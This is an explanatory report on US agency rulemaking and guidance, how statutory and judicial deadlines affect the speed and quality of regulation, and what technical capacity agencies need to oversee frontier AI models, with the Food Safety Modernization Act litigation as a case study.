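# Deadlines for AI rules and guidance, and government's technical capacity to oversee AI

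## Rules, guidance, deadlines and technical capacity

Governments often set deadlines for official bodies to produce regulations, guidance or tests, and those for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to be short. US lawmakers and presidents have ordered agencies to deliver such work on AI within months, sometimes within 30 or 60 days. Whether such deadlines improve or harm the results is an old dispute in administrative law, the law that governs what agencies do, and most of the debate developed around pollution, food and medicines. A newer worry is that agencies built for other work may lack the engineers, equipment and legal powers needed to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Short deadlines add to this problem, because an agency that lacks the people to do a job in a year is unlikely to do it well in two months.

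### How a US agency makes a rule

A rule is a legally binding regulation that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it by statute. Congress delegates this power largely because agencies have technical knowledge and can settle details that a statute leaves open. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure, called notice and comment, and presidents since Ronald Reagan have added a White House review. The Congressional Research Service's primer *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, describes the steps.

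Agency staff first draft the proposal and the reasons for it. For a rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, they must also write a regulatory impact analysis, which studies the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget. OIRA reviews "significant" rules, which include those with large economic effects and those that raise novel legal or policy issues, as an AI rule easily could. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) explains that reviewers check the draft against the president's policies, assess the impact analysis and circulate the text to other interested agencies. They have up to 90 days, which can be extended, and the agency generally cannot go ahead without their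 approval. In fiscal year 2023, OIRA had the equivalent of 55 full-time staff for this work and its other duties, which cover statistics, privacy policy and the approval of government forms.

Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and typically allows at least 30 days for comments. Staff must read the comments and may change the text. A significant rule then goes back to OIRA for a second review. After that, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and replies to the comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Congress can still overturn it by joint resolution, and a court can strike it down.

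Two full-length OIRA reviews and a 30-day comment period take 210 days, not counting time spent drafting or answering comments. OIRA may finish sooner, but the whole process takes one to two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Agency Delay*.

In 2025 President Trump extended White House review to the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress had insulated from presidential control and earlier presidents had left out. The Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), dated April 17, gave those agencies until April 21 to begin full compliance.

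Agencies can sometimes skip the slow parts of rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on government contracts, grants and military functions, among others. It also lets an agency go straight to a final rule where the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and collect comments afterwards. A statutory deadline does not by itself justify skipping the full process, though courts have allowed it where the deadline was very tight and the statute particularly complicated. Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation*, a law firm's commentary, describes an October 2025 OIRA memorandum on rules that remove regulation, which shortens OIRA's review, encourages agencies to use the legal exemptions and reduces consultation.

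### How guidance differs

Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads the law or what practice it recommends. It may be called a manual, circular, advisory or opinion letter, among other names. The Administrative Conference of the United States is the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its chair's office drafted a *Statement of Principles for Agency Guidance Documents* (2024), under which failure to follow guidance cannot by itself be grounds for action against anyone.

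To issue guidance, an agency does not have to publish a proposal, take comments or wait 30 days, although the draft principles advise it to consider seeking public views before or after issuing it. Agencies can therefore issue guidance faster and with fewer resources, and a later official can withdraw it just as easily.

In practice, rules and guidance can be hard to tell apart. Companies may feel they have to follow a regulator's stated preference whatever its legal status, and critics suspect that some agencies rely on this. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) contrasts two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington on guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The court declined to review EPA guidance on mining permits because state authorities were free to ignore it. It did review EPA guidance on air-pollution monitoring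 because that document required state authorities to fix deficient monitoring terms in the permits they issued, even though it included the usual wording that it was not binding.

An agency with a deadline of 30 or 60 days can finish guidance in time, but it can rarely finish a rule unless it skips the public comment period.

### Who sets a deadline, and what follows a miss

Many rules have no fixed deadline. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a public list of drafts awaiting clearance, lists each rule's legal deadline. The entry for a farm-payments rule pending in May 2026 was "None". Agencies have a general duty to act on such rules within a reasonable time, which courts interpret leniently.

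A statutory deadline is a date that Congress writes into law. The word "shall" normally creates a duty to act, while "may" leaves the agency free to do nothing. If an agency misses a date it had a duty to meet, people harmed by the delay can sue, and a judge can order the agency to act but cannot dictate the content of the rule. The agency can still issue the rule after the deadline. Congress can also put pressure on the agency through hearings and budgets, or state an expectation instead of imposing a duty, such as that immigration applications should take no more than 180 days.

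The harshest statutory deadlines include what lawyers call a hammer, a penalty that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. Under a 1984 hazardous waste law, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the EPA failed to regulate them in time. Under a 1990 food labeling law, proposed rules would become final if the Food and Drug Administration did not finish within 24 months. In a 1993 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States objected to hammers that make proposed rules final, and urged Congress to write the fallback rule itself if it wanted one.

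A judicial deadline comes from a court order or a court-approved settlement, often after an agency has missed a deadline or stalled for years. In one case, a court ruled that a three-year delay in regulating ethylene oxide, a dangerous workplace chemical, was unreasonable and gave the agency 30 days to publish a proposal. A court can hold an agency that defies a deadline in contempt and even fine it, though judges very rarely go that far.

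Presidents also set deadlines in executive orders, but outsiders normally cannot enforce them. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) explains that this is because the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and because executive orders carry a standard disclaimer that they create no enforceable rights. Any consequences of a missed deadline are left to the president and his officials. A new president can also revoke the order that set the deadline. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to write rules on how they issue guidance. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and agencies began to repeal the rules they had written under it.

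Finally, an agency can bind itself by putting a date in its own regulations. Most courts treat these deadlines as mandatory, so the agency exposes itself to lawsuits it could have avoided. Mastrodimos suggests that agencies do this to constrain later officials who may not support the policy, and to persuade regulated companies that enforcement is coming so that they comply early.

### The case for deadlines and the case against

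Congress delegates to agencies because they know more than it does, so it can seldom dictate what a rule should contain, but it can dictate when the rule is due. *Deadlines in administrative law*, a 2008 article by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, therefore treats timing as a basic instrument of control over agencies. Deadlines are most useful when an agency is reluctant to act, which may be because an industry has captured it, its managers are poor, or a new administration dislikes the law that an earlier Congress passed. A deadline gives the task higher priority. It also gives outsiders a standard anyone can apply, since a judge can tell whether a date has passed far more easily than decide what time is "reasonable". Delay also does harm, because known hazards stay in place and companies cannot plan.

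Opponents see the same shift in priorities as a drawback, because staff who work on the rule with a deadline are not working on something else that may matter more. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978) adds that outside interests can sue, or threaten to sue, to impose their own priorities on the agency. It also argues that strict limits can rule out methods of consultation that would have brought in better information. Congress also knows less than the agency about how long the work will take, and sometimes chooses a date partly to look decisive. An agency facing such a deadline has reason to favor what it can finish in time, such as a rule with a narrower scope, an interim rule, or guidance instead of regulation.

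Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, put part of this argument into mathematics. They imagine a regulator deciding whether to approve a product, such as a drug, whose true quality it cannot observe. Evidence accumulates from noisy measurements and from occasional accidents. If the regulator's initial uncertainty about quality has variance *s*, and the noise in the measurements has variance σ², then the uncertainty left after time *t* is

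V(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

With *s* and σ² both equal to 1, that is one half after one unit of time and one quarter after three. The regulator approves when the expected benefit is high enough that more evidence is not worth the wait. The model represents a deadline as a bonus for deciding in time. With the bonus, the regulator decides sooner but also approves more products that it should have refused, and these errors can grow exponentially with the size of the bonus. Review times can also become less predictable, even as the average falls.

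These conclusions are deduced from a model that has a single decision-maker, no bargaining with Congress, and approvals that are hard to reverse. The model suits a regulator approving a frontier AI system for release better than one writing guidance that it could amend the following month.

Much of the disagreement is about why the agency is slow. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, argues that penalties for lateness work best when an agency is shirking and has the resources to do the job. If the agency is short of resources, the penalty takes resources from its other work. Gersen and O'Connell reported that some courts relax their scrutiny of rules made under a deadline, but Wu found this extremely rare in federal appeals decisions up to 2024. The agency therefore has to work quickly and still produce a record that satisfies a judge. Wu proposes that Congress reward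 punctual agencies with lighter court review, but acknowledges that this risks worse decisions.

The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that Congress set deadlines for rules only when it can be fairly specific about what it wants and intends to leave the agency little discretion. AI mandates will often not meet that condition, because legislators turn to an agency when they do not know what a good evaluation looks like. The Conference's 1993 recommendation adds that any deadline should come with enough resources for the agency to meet it without distorting its other work.

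### What counts as quality

An agency can meet almost any deadline if nobody examines what it produces, so comparing work done under deadlines requires some measure of its quality. Two measures concern how the agency worked. The first is completeness of analysis, meaning whether the agency considered the costs, benefits and realistic alternatives or, for a test, the main ways a system could do harm. This is easy to check and fairly easy to fake. The Conference complained in 1993 that accumulated requirements were producing "boilerplate-laden documents". The second is public consultation, which covers how long people had to comment, whether they could do so before the rule took effect, and whether the agency answered them.

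Errors found later, such as a safety problem in an approved drug or a dangerous capability that a test missed, are a closer measure of what matters, but they can take years to appear. Whether a rule survives in court is usually known sooner. A judge can set aside a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers, violates the Constitution or was issued without a required procedure, and the agency must show how the facts led to its choice. Using AI to write rules faster could make that harder to show, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported mounting concern that agency decisions would become more difficult to explain and defend. Court records provide little evidence about guidance, which judges often decline to review, and none about the soundness of a rule that nobody challenged.

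It is another sign of haste if an agency has to correct or replace its work soon after publishing it. The reason for the change matters, since a new president may discard sound work. The last measure is whether the document is useful to those who must comply. A company should be able to tell from it what to do, and should have it before the duty begins, because even excellent guidance is of little use once the company has built its compliance systems.

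### The parts of technical capacity

An agency needs technical capacity to judge an AI system without relying on the developer's word. For example, before a company releases a new model, an agency may have to test whether the model could help an intruder break into a hospital's computer network. Such testing is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

The agency first needs staff, in this case security engineers who can design a realistic attack and, if the model fails to carry it out, judge whether the model was incapable or the test was badly built. It also needs computing power, because one attempt proves little and the engineers may want to run thousands. Finally, it needs access to the model, including a version without safeguards. The public version may refuse to help with an attack, and only a version without safeguards would show what the model can do if someone found a way past them.

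Congress can set a deadline without funding the work needed to meet it. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Department of Energy's application to build a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then repeatedly failed to provide the money, and the commission missed the deadline. Mastrodimos recounts that by 2012 the department had about $25 million left for an application process that it expected to cost $14 million a month.

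The remaining part is authority, the legal power to make developers comply. Without it, the hospital test depends on the goodwill of the developer, which can decline to hand over the model or can release it despite the agency's findings.

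## US rulemaking under statutory deadlines: speed, compliance and quality of analysis

A single regulatory law can contain dozens of deadlines. The 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law set at least 44 for the EPA alone, according to Mastrodimos. Researchers therefore have thousands of rules to study, some with deadlines and some without. Their main source is the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions, a list of rules in progress that the Office of Management and Budget publishes about twice a year. Each entry gives any legal deadline and the dates of the main steps, which the agency itself reports. Several of the best-known studies rely on this list, so any errors in it affect all of them.

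### Speed and procedure

When Gersen and O'Connell began their work, no one had basic figures on how often Congress set deadlines. They found that agencies generally acted faster under a deadline, but only modestly. Fewer than a tenth of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and most deadlines applied to a handful of agencies.

A modest gain in speed does not go far when rulemaking usually takes so long. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, puts the average time from a published proposal to a final rule at 500 to 600 days. The agency has to write the proposal first, and *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee 2016) reports a median of 1.7 years from the passage of a law to a published proposal at the Department of the Interior. Together these figures suggest a little over three years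 from law to final rule, though this is a rough estimate because they cover different agencies and periods. Atherley found that a surprising number of deadlines demanded action within two years. To meet one, an agency that usually takes a little over three years would have to cut that time by more than a third.

Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies issued more interim final rules when they had deadlines, so some of the extra speed may come from postponing public comment rather than from faster work. They warned that if courts excuse agencies from notice and comment because of a deadline, agencies may come to use deadlines to avoid it. Agencies may also have issued more interim final rules because Congress set deadlines for urgent problems, where an interim rule would make sense anyway. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, examined OIRA's records and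 found no clear trend in the use of interim final rules over time or from one president to the next.

Judicial deadlines may speed up work more than statutory ones. *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* (Porat 2012), a student-journal article, compared 72 EPA rules with large economic effects, 47 under judicial deadlines and 25 under statutory ones. OIRA reviewed the final versions for an average of 30 days under judicial deadlines and 53 days under statutory ones. The EPA took an average of 506 days to get from proposal to final rule in the judicial group and 814 days in the statutory group. Only the difference in OIRA's review time was statistically significant. The time from proposal to final rule varied widely, with a standard deviation of 806 days in the statutory group, almost as large as the average.

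Porat used short reviews as a sign of less thorough analysis. This is a weak measure for a study of deadlines, because deadlines are supposed to shorten the work and a short review could be efficient. Porat also reports a more direct reason for concern, from the experience of Fraas, who spent decades at OIRA. Fraas thought that rules with judicial deadlines tended to be especially complicated, and that reviewers who were short of time concentrated on the largest issues, which made smaller problems more likely to get through.

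### How often agencies meet their deadlines

Atherley wrote a program to collect every statutory deadline in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2014, and found about 4,320 at 58 agencies. For 2,684 of them, the entry had enough information to tell whether the agency had acted in time. Agencies met 47.4 percent of these and missed about 1,400. They met 46.0 percent of the deadlines in direct mandates, which order an agency to do something to carry out a new law, and 50.6 percent of the rest, which mostly came from standing duties such as reviewing a standard every few years or answering petitions.

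Compliance varied widely among agencies. The EPA met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, while the Departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met between 39 and 41 percent. Compliance also varied from year to year. Agencies met more than 70 percent of their 188 deadlines in 2000 but less than 35 percent of their 180 deadlines in 2011, so the number of deadlines cannot explain the drop. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, both passed in 2010. Atherley describes the rules these laws required as unusually complex and their deadlines as highly ambitious.

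These rates depend on what agencies reported and how Atherley classified it. More than a third of the deadlines lacked usable information, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 29 percent, if agencies met none of those deadlines, to about 67 percent, if they met all of them. When an entry gave only a month, Atherley assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th, which favors the agency. An interim final rule counted as a final rule, so an agency could meet a deadline by postponing public comment. The Agenda also uses broad labels for required actions, such as publishing a proposed rule, and does not record exactly what Congress asked for, so an agency that published a rule on time but left out half of what Congress wanted would count as having complied.

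Estimates of how often agencies miss statutory deadlines vary. Atherley cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which looked at 159 rules with statutory deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had missed 78 percent of the deadlines. Atherley's own figure for that year implies that they missed at least 65 percent. Both figures count any late rule as a missed deadline, whether it is a week late or ten years late.

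Agencies did much better with judicial deadlines, meeting nearly 80 percent of the just under 600 that Atherley found in the same period. The threat of a contempt ruling probably explains part of the gap, but more than 500 of the judicial deadlines fell on the EPA and the Department of the Interior, which also had the best compliance records among the ten agencies with the most statutory deadlines. The EPA met nearly 90 percent of its judicial deadlines and 64.5 percent of its statutory ones, a gap of about 25 percentage points, compared with about 33 for the government as a whole. But the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which manages fisheries and forecasts the weather, met only 46 percent of its 26 judicial deadlines.

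Judicial deadlines can also be easier to meet. In 1993, a labor union and Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workplace exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial compound that is dangerous to inhale. A court rejected their first lawsuit over the delay. They won a second one in 2002, and the court gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable. If they failed, an outside panel would decide. The settlement gave OSHA until October 2004 to publish a proposal and until February 2006 to finish the rule, and the agency met both dates. It had helped to choose them and had more than three years to do the work, whereas Congress usually sets its deadline before the agency has begun.

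### Rules that never appear

To find out how often agencies make no rule at all, Yackee and Yackee identified 390 laws passed between 1947 and 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior new power to regulate. They then searched for rules that cited one of those laws as their authority and that the department had proposed by 1990 and later finalized. The department had issued at least one such rule for 160 of the laws (41 percent). It did so for 45 of the 72 laws that used mandatory language (63 percent) and 115 of the 318 that only gave it permission to regulate (36 percent).

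The overall share rose only to 42 percent when the sample was limited to laws passed by 1980, for which the department had had at least ten years to produce a proposal. The need for more time to respond to recent laws therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Some mandatory instructions had gone unanswered for 20 years or more.

Only 27 of the 390 laws contained deadlines, and all 27 dated from 1967 or later. The study used a statistical model to estimate whether a deadline made a rule more likely, allowing for other differences between the laws, such as their length and importance. In one version of the model, a deadline raised the predicted chance of a rule from 39 to 60 percent. That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent, in two of the three main versions, and was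 not significant in the third. A firmer estimate would be hard to get with so few deadlines in the sample.

Yackee and Yackee doubted that the department lacked the staff and money to do everything Congress asked, because it kept issuing optional rules while mandatory ones were still waiting. That is not strong evidence, since the people who write rules for national parks may not be able to write rules for mines. Another of their results suggests that resources were short. In the most detailed version of the model, a law was less likely to lead to a rule if it passed in a year when the department was already proposing many other rules.

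*Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee, 2014) examined rules that agencies had already proposed over a ten-year period. If a rule had a statutory deadline, the agency was more likely to announce a target date for finishing it, and more likely to finish it. However, those target dates were less accurate, and agencies tended to finish later than they had forecast.

One possible reason is that an agency can hardly announce that it plans to miss a legal deadline, so it may publish an optimistic target that its own staff do not believe. A rule could then miss its target by six months and still arrive earlier than it would have without a deadline. The study is therefore evidence of poor forecasting rather than slow work. Poor forecasts still harm companies, which use them to decide when to start preparing.

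### The political calendar

Agencies also watch the electoral calendar. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) studied all rules with statutory deadlines in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012. They treat a deadline as a management problem in which officials weigh what is politically feasible and what their staff can handle. They found that agencies often missed the statutory date but still issued the rule before the next major election. Such a rule would be a failure by Atherley's measure, but it may have arrived in time for the politicians who wanted it.

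MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, looked at laws passed from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. They argue that a majority in that position wants its rules finished before it loses power, because its successors could steer the agency in another direction. Agencies finalized rules faster in such periods, and faster still when the rules had statutory deadlines. The effect of deadlines is harder to isolate because Congress sets more of them when the people running the agencies share its aims, and those people have their own reasons to hurry.

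A president can speed up rules without a statutory deadline. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes how the Biden administration published its priority rules earlier in the president's last year than previous administrations had, in what the article calls an "April push". The main purpose was to protect the rules from the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress and president overturn rules finished late in the previous administration's term. Revesz headed OIRA at the time, so this is an insider's account. The administration wanted the rules and chose the date itself, unlike an agency that is resisting an instruction from Congress.

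### The quality of the analysis

The most detailed test of whether deadlines lower quality is *Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2010), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. It uses scores for the analyses behind 45 rules that agencies proposed in 2008, all large enough to require a regulatory impact analysis. Each rule received zero to five points on each of 12 questions, including whether the agency had shown that a problem existed, compared alternatives, estimated costs and benefits, and used the analysis in its decision. The average score was 27 out of 60.

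The 12 rules with statutory deadlines averaged 22 points, and the other 33 averaged 29. Haste may not explain the gap, because nine of the 12 were transfer rules, which set out how the government spends or collects money. Many of these updated the rates that Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, pays hospitals and doctors. Agencies seldom estimate the wider costs and benefits of transfer rules, and former OIRA officials said that budget analysts do most of the White House review of them. The table shows transfer rules and other rules separately, using averages calculated from McLaughlin and Ellig's figures.

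| Average score out of 60 | With a statutory deadline | Without a statutory deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rules | 18 (9 rules) | 16 (6 rules) |
| Other rules | 35 (3 rules) | 32 (27 rules) |
| All rules | 22 (12 rules) | 29 (33 rules) |

Within each kind of rule, those with deadlines scored slightly higher. The highest score, 43 points, went to fuel economy standards for cars, which had a statutory deadline. Transfer rules scored badly with or without a deadline, and because they made up most of the deadline group, they pulled its average down.

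McLaughlin and Ellig's regressions, which hold other factors constant, gave the same result. Before they controlled for transfer rules, rules with a statutory deadline scored about 8 points lower than other rules. Afterwards, they scored about 1 point higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 4 points lower to 6 points higher, so a moderate loss of quality is still possible, and a study of 45 rules could easily fail to detect it.

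The study did find lower quality under another kind of time pressure. In May 2008, near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, the White House told agencies to propose by June 1 any rule they wanted to finish before he left office. Rules that completed OIRA review after that date scored about 5 points lower than earlier ones, after adjustment for transfer rules. OIRA did not spend less time reviewing the later rules, so any rushing probably happened inside the agencies. Another possible explanation, mentioned in the study, is that the most capable staff were busy preparing for the change of president.

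Shapiro and Morrall found that impact analyses contained more information when the agency had spent longer developing the rule and when the White House had spent longer reviewing it, according to a Rutgers University notice, the Bloustein School's *New Shapiro article in "Administration and Society"* (2013). According to Porat, they scored about a decade's worth of analyses on features such as whether the agency had discussed all the alternatives.

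That appears to support the view that good analysis takes time, but Shapiro and Morrall noted that cause and effect could run either way. A long review may improve an analysis, or a detailed analysis may take longer to read. If the second explanation is right, a deadline that shortened the review would not harm the analysis. They recommended giving OIRA more staff, which they thought would help in either case. McLaughlin and Ellig found no significant link between review time and quality after allowing for transfer rules. They suggested that OIRA might review some rules seriously and others only nominally, in which case the exact number of days would matter little.

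The Affordable Care Act required agencies to write dozens of difficult rules within a few years. By June 2012, they had missed 47 percent of the law's deadlines, according to a report by the think tank American Action Forum that Atherley cites. Agencies issued some of the rules as interim final rules, which Conover and Ellig examined in *Beware the Rush to Presumption* (2012). Atherley cites their work as evidence that faster rulemaking encourages agencies to cut corners in their analysis.

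It is hard to tell how much of this the deadlines caused. The Obama administration had its own political reasons to implement its main domestic law quickly. Using interim final rules also removed a check on quality, because people outside government could not point out errors or missing costs before the rules took effect. An agency that kept to the same deadline but published a proposal first might have produced a better analysis.

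### Separating the effect of deadlines from other causes

Congress chooses which rules get deadlines, and Gersen and O'Connell found that it tends to choose the more important ones. This probably makes deadlines look less effective in these studies than they are. Important rules are often complicated and controversial, so they would take longer than average without a deadline. If they take about as long as other rules, the deadline may have sped them up considerably. Congress's choice of rules could also hide damage to quality, because agencies are likely to put their best analysts on an important rule, and its analysis might then score well despite the rush.

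Other kinds of selection bias the results in the opposite direction. Studies will overstate how much deadlines speed up rules if Congress sets them mainly when it agrees with the president. They will overstate the harm to the quality of analysis if many deadlines apply to routine payment updates, which rarely receive much analysis. Researchers can allow for differences they can measure, as McLaughlin and Ellig did with transfer rules, but they have no good measure of how difficult a rule is to write or how much an agency's leaders want it.

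A stronger study would compare similar decisions by the same agency under deadlines that differed for reasons unrelated to how hard the decisions were. Ordinary rules seldom allow this comparison because each deals with a different problem. Drug approvals come closer, since one agency makes many similar decisions under the same deadline.

The quality scores also measure only the agency's written analysis. McLaughlin and Ellig think poor analysis probably goes with poor rules, because an agency that never considered an alternative cannot know that it chose the best option. But they acknowledge that testing this would require researchers to agree on what makes a rule good and then measure its results after it took effect.

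The data are also old. Most deadline figures stop by 2014, and the quality scores date from 2008. Since then, the Supreme Court has made weak analysis riskier for agencies. Revesz points to *Ohio v. EPA*, where the Court found in 2024 that the EPA had not adequately explained whether an air pollution rule would still be cost-effective if it applied to fewer states. The same year, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. An agency that rushes a rule today is therefore more likely to lose in court than one that did so in 2008.

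All of the quality scores also come from rules with a formal impact analysis. A 30- or 60-day deadline is more likely to produce guidance than a rule, and guidance seldom comes with such an analysis for researchers to score.

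## The food safety rules: missed deadlines and a lawsuit

The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on January 4, 2011, required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to issue seven sets of regulations, most of them within 18 months. Congress wanted the agency to prevent food contamination instead of mainly responding to it. The FDA missed deadlines for all seven sets. Two advocacy groups, the Center for Food Safety and the Center for Environmental Health, sued in August 2012 and won. The FDA published the last of the main rules in May 2016.

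### Seven rules in 18 months

Under the new rules, food manufacturers would have to identify and control hazards in their plants. Fruit and vegetable farms would have to meet standards for water, manure and hygiene, and importers would have to check their foreign suppliers. Other rules would cover deliberate contamination, sanitary food transport, and conflicts of interest among the private auditors who inspect foreign food plants. The FDA also had to clarify which packing and processing activities turn a farm into a "facility" that must register with the agency. It put that definition into the rule for manufacturers and wrote a separate rule for animal food, so the total remained seven.

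The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss and for Summary Judgment* (2012) sets out the agency's defense. The FDA oversaw more than $450 billion worth of food and had to make the rules fit together. Several hundred employees worked on the law, but the agency had few writers, economists, lawyers and subject experts with the right knowledge, and several rules needed the same people at once. It therefore started with the four rules it thought would do most for public health and left the rules on deliberate contamination, transport and auditors for later. The government argued that nothing suggested Congress cared more about the dates than about careful work, and that hasty rules would invite legal challenges and revisions.

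White House review, as well as the shortage of specialists, contributed to the delay. The FDA sent drafts of the first four proposals to the White House in November and December 2011, less than a year after the law passed. It published two of them in January 2013 and the others that July and October, 13 to 22 months after sending the drafts. The White House was not solely responsible, since the FDA was revising the drafts in response to other agencies' comments and had asked for more review time.

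Even if the White House had reviewed the rule for manufacturers promptly, the FDA would have had only one month to read the comments and write the final version. Drafting the rule took about ten months, although the agency had started before the law passed, and two full White House reviews and a short comment period would have taken another seven. Jones Day's *Court Injunction Will Require the FDA to Accelerate the Roll Out* (2013), a law firm's commentary, reports that the FDA in fact extended the comment period on its first two proposals from four months to eight after numerous requests. The agency estimated that those two rules would cost businesses more than $1 billion a year.

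### What the law says about a missed date

The groups sued under section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts "shall" compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. A plaintiff can use the provision when an agency fails to issue a rule by a statutory deadline, but not to challenge an agency's general mismanagement of public land.

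If Congress has set no date, most courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable by weighing six factors. They come from a 1984 case about telephone charges, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, known as *TRAC*:

1. whether the time taken is governed by a "rule of reason"
2. whether Congress gave a timetable or otherwise indicated how fast the agency should move
3. whether the delay affects human health and welfare or only economic interests
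4. how speeding up this action would affect the agency's other priorities
5. whose interests the delay harms, and how badly
6. whether the agency acted improperly, although a court can find a delay unreasonable without this

The Congressional Research Service says the first factor matters most and the results are hard to predict. Courts often find delays of more than two or three years unreasonable, but the *TRAC* court excused a five-year delay. The same court later ruled that almost six years was too long for a rule on cadmium, a toxic metal, because workers' health was at risk. It ordered the agency to finish within several months.

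Courts disagree about whether to weigh these factors when an agency has missed a date set by Congress. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Department of the Interior was late in designating protected habitat for an endangered fish, and blamed a backlog caused by a 13-month spending freeze that Congress had imposed. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, ruled that it should not weigh the factors and had no discretion to excuse the department, because the word "shall" in the statute made the deadline mandatory. On this view, an action is "unlawfully withheld" once the statutory date has passed, and courts consider whether a delay is reasonable only when there is no fixed date. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits take the same approach.

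The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, weighs the factors even when an agency has missed a statutory deadline, and the Eighth Circuit has followed it. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drug applications. The court still refused to order a decision on Barr's application, because moving Barr to the front of the line would have pushed every other applicant back a place. Wu calls the automatic approach an outlier. The D.C. Circuit's position matters more than most courts' because many statutes send challenges to agency decisions there, often exclusively.

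### How the judge weighed the FDA's defense

The groups had filed their case in northern California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In April 2013, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* that the FDA had broken the law. The agency had asked her to apply the *TRAC* factors, but she held that Ninth Circuit precedent did not allow her to weigh them when Congress had set a date, so the difficulty of the work did not excuse the delay.

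Judge Hamilton then considered what to order. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a violation does not always lead to an injunction, and the judge must ask whether one is needed to achieve the statute's purpose. Hamilton reasoned that Congress wanted safe food and also wanted the rulemaking finished, so an order with dates would serve both aims. But she agreed with the FDA that poorly considered rules would not make food safer. She told the two sides to propose a schedule together, warning that any date she chose herself would "necessarily be arbitrary". In this case, the disagreement among the courts had more effect on whether the FDA had broken the law than on how much time it received.

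The two sides could not agree on a schedule. The FDA offered only "target timeframes" that ran well into 2016. According to the Center for Food Safety, the agency claimed it could change them on its own. *Court Rejects FDA's "Target Timeframes" for FSMA Regulations and Orders Publication* (Carvajal, 2013) describes Hamilton's June order. She rejected the FDA's targets as inadequate and the plaintiffs' dates as too strict. She also refused to remove the White House review without some sign that officials there were using it to delay the rules unduly. The FDA had to publish the remaining proposals by November 30, 2013, close all comment periods by March 31, 2014, and publish every final rule by June 30, 2015.

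The FDA soon asked for more time on two proposals. In August, Hamilton allowed two more months for the transport proposal but none for the one on deliberate contamination, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2013). She expressed sympathy for the agency but said its dispute was with Congress.

The FDA appealed, then dropped the appeal in a February 2014 settlement that gave it two to eleven more months for the final rules. The new dates were for sending the rules to the *Federal Register*, which then needed time to publish them (Carvajal 2014, *New Schedule Set for Issuance of FSMA Rules*). The settlement dates below come from another law firm's summary, Barnes & Thornburg's *FDA Agrees to New Deadlines for Rules Implementing FSMA*. The last three columns show when each document appeared in the *Federal Register*.

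| Rule | Statutory date | Settlement date | First proposal | Second proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard controls, human food | July 4, 2012 | Aug. 30, 2015 | Jan. 16, 2013 | Sept. 29, 2014 | Sept. 17, 2015 |
| Hazard controls, animal food | July 4, 2012 | Aug. 30, 2015 | Oct. 29, 2013 | Sept. 29, 2014 | Sept. 17, 2015 |
| Produce safety | Proposal by Jan. 4, 2012; final rule a year after comments close | Oct. 31, 2015 | Jan. 16, 2013 | Sept. 29, 2014 | Nov. 27, 2015 |
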